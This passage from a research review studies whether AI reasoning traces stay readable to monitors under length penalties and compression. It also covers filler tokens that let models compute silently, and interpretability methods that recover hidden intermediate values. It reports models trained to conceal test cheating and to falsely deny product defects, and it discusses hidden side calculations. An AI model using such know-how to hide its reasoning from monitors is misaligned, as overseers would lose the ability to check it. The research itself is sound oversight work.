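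Some of the measured loss comes from the scoring rule, because the monitor was instructed not to count a mention that only confirmed an answer the model had already reached. When Qwen3-8B gave the planted answer, the monitor classified the trace as ignoring the planted sentence in 40% of cases with the 512-token target, compared with 6% originally. In those cases, the information was probably missing from the trace. Qwen3-4B more often kept the sentence but presented it as support for a clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A person reading one of these traces would still see that the colleagues' opinion was in the prompt, and could ask the question again without it.

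Length training also made some models easier to influence. Adding the claim about what doctors most frequently diagnose raised the probability of the wrong option by 0.25 in the original Olmo and by 0.39 after GLP. For Qwen3-4B with the 512-token target, the effect of the colleagues' opinion rose from 0.21 to 0.31. A model can therefore be as easy to monitor as before and still give more answers that depend on a bad hint. There was no such increase for sycophancy.

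All of these tests use single questions and small models. The researchers considered a benchmark in which an agent pursues a hidden objective during a long task, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough to test.

### Earlier results on length penalties

Two earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether length penalties make reasoning harder to monitor. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) predicted that they would, and confirmed this in toy tasks with a penalty on any reasoning above a fixed length.

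ThinkPrune also penalizes only responses above a fixed length, and it did the least damage in the newer tests. The results may be compatible, since a threshold of 3,000 or 4,000 tokens leaves room to mention a hint. A much tighter threshold could leave too little room for both the steps that help a model answer and text that would help only a monitor. The large losses with L1's 512-token target fit that explanation, although L1 differs from a threshold penalty in other ways.

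In *Reasoning Under Pressure* (2025), MacDermott, Wei and colleagues penalised the number of words and found no consistent effect on monitorability. But their models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so a counter that splits text at spaces would treat a whole sentence as one word. This reduced the measured length without necessarily removing any information, but a monitor that couldn't read Chinese couldn't have used any of the reasoning. Counting tokens would close this loophole, though models might still switch to whichever language needs fewer tokens.

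### When the reader needs the whole derivation

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested whether compressing reasoning removes steps that a reader would need. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions, with eight attempts at each, and penalised length only when all eight were correct. Responses up to the median length were not penalised. Above the median, the penalty rose linearly with length, from 0 to 1 for the longest response.

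A language model judge rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings. The table compares the model before compression and after 200 training steps.

| Test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Monitorability before | Monitorability after |
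|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.4 | 44.3 | 3.79 | 3.48 |
| MMLU-Pro | 78.6 | 75.5 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| AIME | 77.9 | 58.8 | 3.87 | 3.63 |

The penalty applied only to questions that the model solved on every attempt, but the model also shortened its reasoning on harder ones, and its accuracy on AIME fell by 19 points. In one AIME problem, the compressed model had to count the solutions of an equation in an interval that excluded both endpoints. Instead of working through one case, it applied a general rule that gave ten solutions. That case had only nine, so the model's final answer was 150 instead of 149.

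In another example, compression removed information without changing the answer. A multiple-choice question asked which of ten statements about neural networks was true. In the compressed trace, the model wrote that many were false, marked option H as true and chose it. H was correct, but the trace contained no evidence that the model had considered the other options individually.

Much of the text that compression removed may have had little influence on the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, compression cut the average trace from about 71 sentences to 24. Anwar and colleagues used Du and colleagues' method of resampling from different points in a trace to look for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer. They found at least one in 41.9% of the original traces and 37.4% of the compressed ones, a difference well within the margin of error. However, this method misses necessary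 steps that the model would have written in almost any attempt.

Compression also made the traces easier to control. The model's compliance with CoT-Control instructions on GPQA questions rose from 3.2% to 9.1%. Shorter traces give the model fewer chances to break a rule, but compliance was still 6.1% after adjusting for length.

### Restoring information without restoring the length

Anwar and colleagues then tried to recover the lost information with a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much the trace reveals about the output. The model writes n traces z and outputs o for the same prompt x. The reward for attempt i is

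r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [ log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) · Σ_k p(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

The reward compares the probability of the output given its own trace with its average probability across all n traces, and divides the result by the output's length. Suppose a model writes "7.2%" with probability 0.9 after that answer's own trace, but with an average probability of 0.45 across all the traces. If the answer counts as one token, the reward is log(0.9/0.45), or about 0.69. If every trace makes "7.2%" equally likely, the reward is zero. The researchers concentrated training on the least informative traces. They also penalised changes in what the model outputs after a given trace, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

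On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56% of the monitorability lost to compression and kept 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME, and also kept most of the savings on both. A modest amount of extra text can therefore restore a good deal of what a reader needs, according to a language model judge. The coverage rating doesn't test whether the model used the reasoning, so a derivation that played no part in reaching the answer could also score well.

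To check whether longer traces alone would help, the researchers trained other models with a reward for every reasoning token. For the compressed model, this worked about as well as the mutual-information reward, but it mostly failed in other cases, as the next table shows.

| Test | Before (%) | Length reward (%) | Mutual-information reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat on tests | 1.4 | 3.9 | 37.4 |
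| False denials of product defects | 39.5 | 38.8 | 93.1 |
| HarmBench | 63.8 | 58.6 | 74.6 |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1 | 64.7 | 73.4 |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5 | 61.4 | 69.8 |

The first two rows give the share of bad outputs that a monitor detected from the trace. Both involve models that had learned in earlier training to conceal what they were doing. The last three rows give a monitor's average accuracy on safe and unsafe responses when predicting, from part of a trace, whether the model would comply with a harmful request.

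The three safety benchmarks provide little evidence about longer reasoning because the researchers limited traces to 500 tokens. The original model already used more than 480 on average, so the length reward could add fewer than 20 on average. The coding test provides much stronger evidence, since traces there grew from an average of 53 tokens to 233, nearly the same length as with the mutual-information reward, but the monitor still missed about 96% of the cheating programs.

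The contrast with the compressed model may arise because the two models left out different information. Compression had removed steps from derivations, and a model that writes more will probably restore some of them. The cheating model had left out an admission of cheating that would have fit in its original 53 tokens, and rewarding it for writing more gave it no reason to include one. In a longer training run, it padded its traces by copying in the finished program, and almost all of the monitor's detections in that run came from the copied code.

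## Can a model compute over tokens that say nothing?

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots after the question, contain none of the model's reasoning, whereas even a heavily compressed trace contains some. Even if a model answers more accurately with the dots than without them, a monitor can't learn from them how the model reached its answer, because the same dots follow every question.

### How dots can hold intermediate results

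At every token position, a transformer has a long list of numbers, its internal state, which each layer updates. A mechanism called attention lets later positions use that state, so even a filler token such as a dot gives the model another position where it can compute.

Suppose the question is to find 24% of 30 plus 15% of 40. The network could compute 7.2 at one dot and 6 at another, using the same layers for both. At the position where the answer begins, higher layers could then read the two results and add them to get 13.2. The dots are identical as text, but their positions differ, so the network can use them for different calculations. Without dots, it has to do both multiplications in the few positions between the end of the question and the answer.

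### Parallel work and serial depth

Dots let a model do more calculations in parallel, but they don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps. In a model with 60 layers, 100 dots add 6,000 layer updates, but information still passes through at most 60 layers between the question and the answer because it can only move upwards. If the model writes 100 tokens of real reasoning instead, each token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so the chain can run through about 6,000 layers. A dot is also fed back in at the bottom, but it carries no result because it is the same whatever the top layer computed.

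Despite this limit, filler could still help with some problems that look sequential. For example, adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven dependent steps, but adding them in pairs takes only three rounds.

A transformer that must answer at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, the complexity class that circuits of fixed depth can handle. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) points out that this limit still holds with filler tokens, as long as their number grows only polynomially with the length of the problem. Dots therefore probably can't replace written steps for finding routes on ever larger maps of one-way streets. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) adds that with enough filler, transformers can express every problem in TC⁰.

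Filler can also add computational power within that limit. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves this for transformers that store their internal numbers at a fixed precision. Without filler, these transformers can compute only some of the functions in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰, but with polynomially many filler tokens they can compute all of them. London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which the models learned with filler but apparently couldn't without it.

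*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) introduces a measure of hidden computation called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the number of dependent steps a network can take without passing through text that people can read. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) reports that in a standard transformer this depth is proportional to the number of layers. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the computation in the company's present frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, a large increase in depth can't explain why newer OpenAI models can do more without writing.

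### A small model learns to use dots

Early tests on commercial models mostly found no benefit from filler tokens, although GPT-4 gained about 10 points on GSM8K in one test. When Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with dots in 2023, the models did no better than when they answered immediately. Pfau and colleagues note that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common question-answering and mathematics tests. The researchers wanted to know whether transformers were incapable of using filler or had never learned to.

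"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained small models from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model sees a list of numbers and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero, adding the digits in each position separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers qualify because their first digits and their second digits each add up to 10, which ends in 0.

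Dots suit this puzzle because the model can examine all the pairs at once, and six dots are enough for the list's six pairs. In one layer, the model adds up a different pair at each dot, getting 90 at the dot for 73 and 27. In the next layer, it checks at each dot whether a third number would bring the sum to 00, and at this dot 10 does. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. A list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs but 220 possible triples, so storing the pairs saves a lot of computation.

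The models had four layers and 34 million parameters. On lists of six numbers, they could learn the puzzle with or without dots. On lists of 12, they reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without dots, they reached 66%, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random, even after five times as many passes through the training data. The researchers also froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them, so the dots held information that the answer depended on.

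However, the models learned to compute with dots only when given very specific training examples. Half of the examples contained dots, and the other half wrote out the sum of every pair, a calculation the model can do in parallel across the dots. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 numbers, no better than without filler. Other models were trained on examples of written reasoning in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do when people reason. In eight of nine runs, these models didn't learn to use dots. The ninth scored over 95%, but it hardly needed the dots, since it scored 93% with a tenth of them.

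Pfau and colleagues therefore thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit. They expected the ability to emerge later if ordinary text contained enough parallel reasoning.

### Newer models benefit without special training

By the end of 2025, some commercial models could use filler. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems, which they had to answer immediately. Each prompt included ten solved examples, and in the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%, a net gain of about 53 problems (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷).

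Greenblatt also tested generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. These are some of the results, in per cent correct:

| Model | Competition, no filler | Competition, filler | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | 35.5 | 28.3 | 35.0 |
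| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 43.2 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 16.7 | 18.0 |

The Claude and Gemini models in the table gained between 5 and 14 points, except that Gemini 3 Pro lost more than 21 points on arithmetic. GPT-4.1 showed no reliable change. The small gains for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3 on competition problems were barely significant (p = 0.049 and 0.031). With this many comparisons, one or two such results could be due to chance.

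A reader of the post suggested that the prompt might have helped merely by signalling that a correct answer was expected, since it said that the filler would give the model extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5. Accuracy hardly changed when he removed that statement (50.4%) or called the numbers "distractor tokens" (51.1%). Telling the model there would be filler but supplying none left accuracy at 45.8%, about the same as with no filler at all.

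For Opus 4.5, the content of the filler made little difference either. Rows of dots gave 50% and 300 words of lorem ipsum, a meaningless placeholder Latin, gave 51%, so the fixed text of a template might have a similar effect. Repeating the problem five times also gave 51%. Repetition worked better than filler for some models, and it raised Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2% to 68.3%. But a repeated problem isn't strictly filler, because a model reads from left to right and can use the end of the first copy when it processes the beginning of the second.

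Greenblatt estimated the benefit by how long a strong competition student would need to solve a problem. Repeating the problem lets a capable model handle problems that would take the student about 1.3 times as long, and filler extends the limit by about as much. Filler may help only with arithmetic, which would still raise the overall score because the competition problems involve a lot of calculation.

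Filler may also help a model recall facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall 86 and then radon without writing out its reasoning. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three such steps rose from 18% to 34%.

### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

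Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested more models on similar arithmetic expressions and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. They gave each model ten solved examples and used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. For ten of the 13 models, they could write "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply, which left it no room to reason in words. The results for those ten were as follows, in per cent correct:

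| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
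| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on arithmetic, close to Greenblatt's 12. Only the three closed models clearly benefited on arithmetic, but several open-weight models also did on multiplication. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model needs some minimum ability at a task before filler can help. This fits the results for models that scored 10% to 20% on arithmetic, but not for DeepSeek V3.2, which scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without filler and gained nothing from it.

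The researchers also compared 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, US states, digits of pi and the word "pause" repeated. Almost every kind helped Opus 4.5 and none did harm, though random tokens helped only with arithmetic. Qwen3-235B was much more sensitive to the kind of filler. Random numbers and digits of pi lowered its multiplication score when the prompt had no solved examples, but they were among the most helpful kinds when the prompt included ten solved examples with the same filler. All 17 kinds helped it on a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code.

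Filler can change a model's score by changing its output format, so not every effect of filler should be attributed to hidden calculation. In a separate run on the researchers' own servers, Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication without filler and close to 0% after lists of animals, fruits or colours, because the lists led it to drop the short answer format and write very long outputs. Gemini 3 Pro's drop on arithmetic might have a similar cause, though Greenblatt doesn't explain it.

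### The 30-point gain

The largest gain in the study went to Claude Opus 4.6, whose arithmetic score rose from 61.7% to 91.7%. This is also among the least reliable results. Users can't write the start of the reply for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, so these models sometimes reasoned in words before answering instead of following the instruction. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses, which were more likely to come from hard problems.

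For example, suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 problems without writing out its reasoning. With filler, it writes out its reasoning for 90 of the 100 and answers only the ten easiest directly, all correctly. Its measured accuracy on direct answers rises from 60% to 100%, although filler hasn't helped it solve any more problems.

Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its arithmetic responses when the researchers asked it to produce counting filler. Judging by the reported margins of error, its score with filler is based on roughly 80 of 1,000 problems and its score without filler on about 400. Opus 4.5 gives an idea of how much bias comes from discarding responses that contain reasoning. It scored 67.4% when it was free to reason and the researchers discarded those responses, but 57.0% when they wrote the start of its reply.

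With filler, Opus 4.6's multiplication score rose from 65.7% to 72.8%. The error margins are about the size expected from all 1,000 problems, so this gain is more credible. GPT-5.2's score rose by 3.0 points on arithmetic and fell by 2.3 on multiplication, but about half of its arithmetic responses with filler seem to be missing. GPT-5.5 scored over 98% on both tasks without filler, so it had almost no room to improve.

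### Gains without access to the question

If dots hold intermediate results, they should help only at positions that can attend to the question. Of two relevant tests by Baherwani and colleagues, one supports this prediction and the other counts against it.

One test compared filler placed before and after the question. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication score from 71.8% to 80.7%, while repeating it before the question raised the score only to 73.4%. On arithmetic, filler after the question added 6.7 points, and filler before it subtracted 1.6. This would be expected if the model uses the extra positions to work on the problem, since the computation at each position can't draw on later tokens.

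The other test left the filler after the question but blocked its access to all the earlier text. On multiplication with no solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with counting filler and 60.7% with blocked filler. In another run, the scores were 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with filler and 48.8% with blocked filler. The blocked filler positions couldn't have worked on the question, because they had no information about it. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler may instead change how the answer position distributes its attention, or help by increasing the distance between question and answer.

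Both results may be right, because they come from different models and the gains in the second test were small. But the second test means a higher score with filler isn't enough to show hidden reasoning, so researchers have to look inside the model.

Baherwani and colleagues did some of this with Qwen3-235B on the variable-counting task, where animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers. They ran the model with Fibonacci filler and replaced the internal states at the filler positions with states from a run with animal names. Replacing them in the first 30 or so layers recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy, while replacing them in layer 70 or above made the answers slightly worse. They also trained a simple classifier to pick the right answer from the states at the filler positions. At layer 75, it was right 70% of the time with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci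 numbers (guessing would give 20%). Without filler, a classifier reached 56%. Animal filler therefore carried more information about the answer, though a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

### Values that appear at the dots

The most detailed look inside comes from Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, who studied DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Both are open-weight models, so researchers can examine their internal states. The tasks all had intermediate values that the researchers knew in advance:

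- adding a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93
- adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
- giving one letter of a name, such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state
- solving a system of equations with invented variable names, some of them irrelevant

In one system, in effect, *bec* is 50, *cad* is 2 × *bec* − 21, and the model has to find 2 × *cad* − 29. Starting from 50, it has to compute 100, 79, 158 and then 129. The task does not require recalling facts. The models had to answer immediately, after five solved examples with the same kind of filler. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

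| Task | DeepSeek V3, no filler | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, no filler | Kimi K2, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 | 72 | not reported | not reported |
| Two facts | 21 | 24 | 27 | 36 |
| Letter of a name | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| System of equations | 31 | 61 | 18 | 36 |

Accuracy on the equations roughly doubled for both models, though Kimi K2 was given an easier version. DeepSeek V3 had gained almost nothing on Greenblatt's arithmetic, so a model that doesn't benefit from filler on one task may still benefit on another. Very long filler reduced the benefit. On the first task, accuracy was about 10 points lower when the numbers or letters used as filler were scrambled than when they were in order.

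Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in words. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning trace, filler raised its accuracy on the equations from 31% to 46%. The model also did better with filler it wrote itself, even though a reader could learn nothing from it. In the 71% of attempts where it followed the required format, accuracy was 39% after it wrote 25 dots and 46% after it counted to 25, compared with 29% without filler.

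Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what happened at the dots. A model normally turns its internal state into token probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that final step to the state at an earlier layer, showing which tokens that state would make most likely. For tungsten plus carbon, one would look for the atomic numbers, 74 and 6, and their sum, 80.

In DeepSeek V3, the first number was strongest at the beginning of the filler and the second at later positions. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. At the best combination of layer and position, the lens ranked the first number highest in 79% of correctly answered questions, the second in 58% and the sum in 89%. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was mostly missing. The model had therefore recalled the numbers but failed to add them,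 which a reader could not tell from the dots.

Adding filler also changed where the answer position in DeepSeek V3 directed its attention. The share going to the question fell from up to 16% to 3% or 4%, while 13% to 18% went to the filler positions. These attended to the question in turn, relaying information from it to the answer position.

On the equations, the lens results agree with the theory about depth. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, one after another from lower to higher layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. The dots seem to have let DeepSeek V3 spread its usual single-pass calculation over more positions, rather than reason step by step silently. Brauer and colleagues caution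 that they made this comparison visually and on a single task.

### Moving values from one problem to another

The logit lens shows what a state contains but not whether the answer depends on it. To test that, Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on two similar problems and copied the keys and values for the filler positions from one run (the donor) into the other (the target), leaving the target's question unchanged. Keys and values are two sets of numbers that a model saves for each position so that later positions can use them.

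If the target asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, the answer is 35 + 93 = 128. A donor about Kierkegaard, who died at 42, would give 42 + 93 = 135. If the dots hold the age and the model relies on them, copying them from the donor to the target should push the target's answer towards 135.

It did push answers toward the donor's. Across 500 pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the model's most probable next tokens, and the model gave it 13% of the time. On the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th across 409 pairs. The model changed its answer in 34.7% of cases but gave the donor's answer in only 6.4%, so most of the new answers belonged to neither problem. The other 65% stayed the same, perhaps because the model could still recover the answer from the original question.

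A more selective test gives the strongest evidence that particular dots hold particular values. Brauer and colleagues paired two-fact problems that differed only in the first fact. Copying all 53 filler positions raised the donor's answer by 70 places. Copying only the 12 positions where the lens showed the first fact raised it by 65 places, while copying the other 41 raised it by 12 and never produced the donor's answer. The second fact showed the same pattern. A general disturbance from copying would not have depended so much on which positions the researchers copied.

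These results are hard to explain if filler only adds distance or redirects attention, at least in this model and on these tasks. Blocking the filler's access to the question on the equations task could test this further. If the model uses the dots to work on the problem, most of the 30-point gain should disappear.

### Reading the values without knowing them

An auditor wouldn't know in advance which values to look for. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a method that needs no training and no answer key:

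1. Record the internal state at every filler position and layer.
2. Apply the logit lens to the upper half of the layers, and subtract each token's average probability across many problems, which removes tokens that always appear.
3. Add up the scores over all positions and layers, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. Show the list to a language model, without the question or the answer, and ask which values the first model was working with.

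One such list began with 硼, the Chinese word for boron, and also included "Neptune", "Np", 93 and 5. These suggest neptunium (atomic number 93) and boron (atomic number 5).

The table covers only problems that the models answered correctly. It shows how often the right value was among the top two tokens on the list, and how often it was among the top two guesses of the better judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the two-fact task, both values had to be in the top two.

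| Task and model | Top two tokens (%) | Judge's top two guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 94.3 |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 82.3 |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 90.0 |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 90.2 |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 |

The method recovered the hidden values in 82% to 94% of cases with the judge and 35% to 85% without it. The judge helped most where it could combine clues, such as an element's name and its number. It added nothing on the equations, where the variable names were meaningless.

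The judge might also have guessed well from general knowledge, so several controls tested for this. Given the list from a different problem, the judge was right about 1% of the time. Removing everything but the numbers from DeepSeek V3's two-fact lists lowered the judge's score from 82.3% to 36.4%. Keeping the words but replacing the two correct numbers with random ones lowered it to 39.2%. The judge was therefore mostly choosing among numbers on the list, using the words as a guide.

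The method has limits as a monitoring tool. Each hidden value was a number or a name, which the model's vocabulary can express directly. An intention to deceive may not correspond to any single token, though related words could reveal it. The logit lens also misses calculations that happen in the attention pattern or in a form unlike any token. Neither model was trained to hide its calculations, and one that was might store them differently. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, which only the developer can grant for a closed model.

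### Training and written reasoning

If a little training could strengthen a model's ability to compute over filler tokens, a developer might do so by accident. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen it deliberately in Qwen3-235B and failed. In one experiment, they trained the model on multiplication with reinforcement learning, letting it choose its own filler and rewarding only correct answers. The model soon used certain kinds of filler far more than others, and it got better at multiplication, but filler did not measurably improve its accuracy. On 10,000 test problems, a version trained this way scored 73.2% without filler, 73.6% with random numbers supplied by the researchers and 73.3% with random numbers it wrote itself, differences well within chance.

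They also trained the model to imitate Opus 4.5's filler and answers. The model learned to reproduce the filler but was just as accurate without it. This isn't surprising, because whatever Opus 4.5 computes over those tokens doesn't appear in the text, so the model couldn't copy it. Pfau and colleagues' small models had also needed to see the intermediate sums written out.

These failures involve one model that benefits from counting filler only in some settings, so they don't show that training can't work. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier work by Goyal and colleagues in which models trained with special pause tokens from the start improved on several benchmarks. Adding the tokens only in later training gave mixed results. Developers would also have a reason to try, because a model can process a block of supplied filler all at once but has to write reasoning one token at a time, which can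 cost more and makes users wait. Filler can also help a model carry out a second, undisclosed calculation alongside its main task, though so far only in artificial tests.

For now, written reasoning helps models far more than filler does. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 51.0% with filler and 45.2% with neither. Filler therefore improved accuracy about an eighth as much as reasoning did. Counting to 3,000 instead of 300 did not close the gap, as the model then solved 50.2%.

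## When accuracy survives a constraint, has the reasoning moved out of sight?

Suppose a model must keep each reasoning step to a few words and its accuracy stays the same. The limit may have done no harm because the model didn't need the missing words. Or the model may now do that part of the reasoning inside its layers, so that the remaining text no longer matters. Comparing accuracy with and without the limit can't separate these explanations. It helps to also measure no-reasoning accuracy, which is the model's accuracy when it must answer at once.

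### What three accuracy figures can show

If a model needs to write out steps to solve a task, a constraint that removes those steps must lower its accuracy. If accuracy holds, the model either still wrote the steps it needed or didn't need to write them. The model's accuracy without written reasoning limits how many answers the second possibility can explain.

The figures in this table are invented. They give the number of correct answers on the same 100 problems.

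| Free | Constrained | No reasoning | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 88 | 20 | At least 68 of the 88 correct answers depended on something the model wrote |
| 90 | 88 | 85 | At least 3 of the 88 did, and the other 85 could have gone either way |
| 90 | 55 | 20 | The constraint cost 35 answers, and at least 35 of the 55 that remained depended on writing |
| 90 | 22 | 20 | The constraint removed nearly all the useful reasoning, and the model could not replace it |

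The minimum is constrained accuracy minus no-reasoning accuracy. If the model can solve only 20 problems without writing, silent calculation can account for at most 20 of its 88 correct answers. Comparing the results problem by problem can raise the minimum. In the second row, for example, the model might solve 88 problems under the constraint and 85 without reasoning, but only 78 in both conditions. The minimum number of answers that depended on writing would then be ten instead of three.

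None of these rows proves that reasoning has moved into the model's layers. The second row is consistent with this, but the model may still have relied on its text for problems it could have solved without the text. Editing the text and checking whether the answer changes would help settle this. The free-form text may also never have mattered, as on most of the easier science questions that Lanham and colleagues tested, where a constraint would have had little reasoning to displace. To show that reasoning moved, an experimenter would have to find that edits to the text changed the answers before the constraint was applied but not after, with accuracy unchanged.

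The subtraction also requires measuring no-reasoning accuracy correctly. A reasoning model's trace has to be turned off, or the result doesn't measure what the model can do without written reasoning. A model may also ignore an instruction to answer at once, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did in the filler experiments. A model that answers inconsistently will, by chance, solve some problems in one condition and miss them in another, so comparisons of individual problems need several attempts at each.

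### When the computation is lost

Fan's comparison of output modes includes a clear case of lost computation. GPT-4o-mini attempted 100 hard MATH problems in four modes. JSON mode guaranteed valid JSON but prescribed no fields. The long template was Fan's 1,774-character prompt. In the forced function call, the model wrote no reasoning before its answer.

| Output mode | Correct (%) | Median tokens |
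|---|---|---|
| Free form | 60 | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51 | 436 |
| Long JSON template | 34 | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10 | 328 |

Forcing GPT-4o-mini to call the function lowered its score by 50 points. The drop would have been small if the model could have solved these problems silently. When it could choose whether to call the function, it did so on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. The more capable GPT-4o wrote ordinary text alongside its function call in 70 of 100 responses and also scored 57%, against 56% in free form. The main problem was therefore the missing reasoning rather than the function call.

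If the model's no-reasoning accuracy is roughly 10%, at least 41 of its 51 correct answers in JSON mode depended on something it wrote, and so did at least 24 of its 34 correct answers with the long template. But the forced function call is only a rough substitute for a no-reasoning test. The call's arguments had a median length of 328 tokens, so the model wrote more than a bare number, and the function-call format may itself have lowered accuracy. If a cleaner test gave 25%, the minimum for JSON mode would fall from 41 answers to 26.

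Token counts don't reliably show how much useful reasoning the text contained. The model wrote more with the long template than in free form but scored 26 points lower. In JSON mode, it wrote 42% less than in free form and scored 9 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

### Could template text act as filler?

Much of the text in a JSON response has nothing to do with the problem. For the television question, a company's template might produce this:

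`{"schema_version": "2.1", "notice": "Figures may be rounded.", "answer": "7.2%"}`

The version number and the notice are the same in every response. Since some models answer more accurately after dots or counting, they might also benefit from fixed template text like this. Fan's experiments did not test this, and it isn't clear that anyone has.

Such an effect would depend on where the text appears. A notice between the question and the answer gives the model extra positions to compute at, but one after the answer comes too late to help. A description of the required fields could also provide extra positions if it follows the question in the prompt. Templates that make the model restate the problem might help a little more, because repeating the problem helped some models more than filler did.

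Any benefit would probably be small, like the gains from filler on Greenblatt's competition problems. GPT-4o-mini clearly did poorly despite its 328 tokens of function arguments. But even a small benefit would matter for the three-figure test. If Opus 4.5 scored 60% on the competition problems in some terse format, its no-reasoning accuracy of 45% would mean that at least 15 points depended on written reasoning. Using its 51% accuracy with filler as the baseline would reduce that to 9 points. A fair no-reasoning test should therefore include the same fixed text as the constrained condition.

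An experimenter could have the decoder insert the same notice before the answer in one version and after it in another, so that the model writes only the answer. Higher accuracy with the notice first would suggest a filler effect. It wouldn't prove hidden calculation, since filler helped one model slightly even when it had no access to the question.

### Why hard tasks should need written steps

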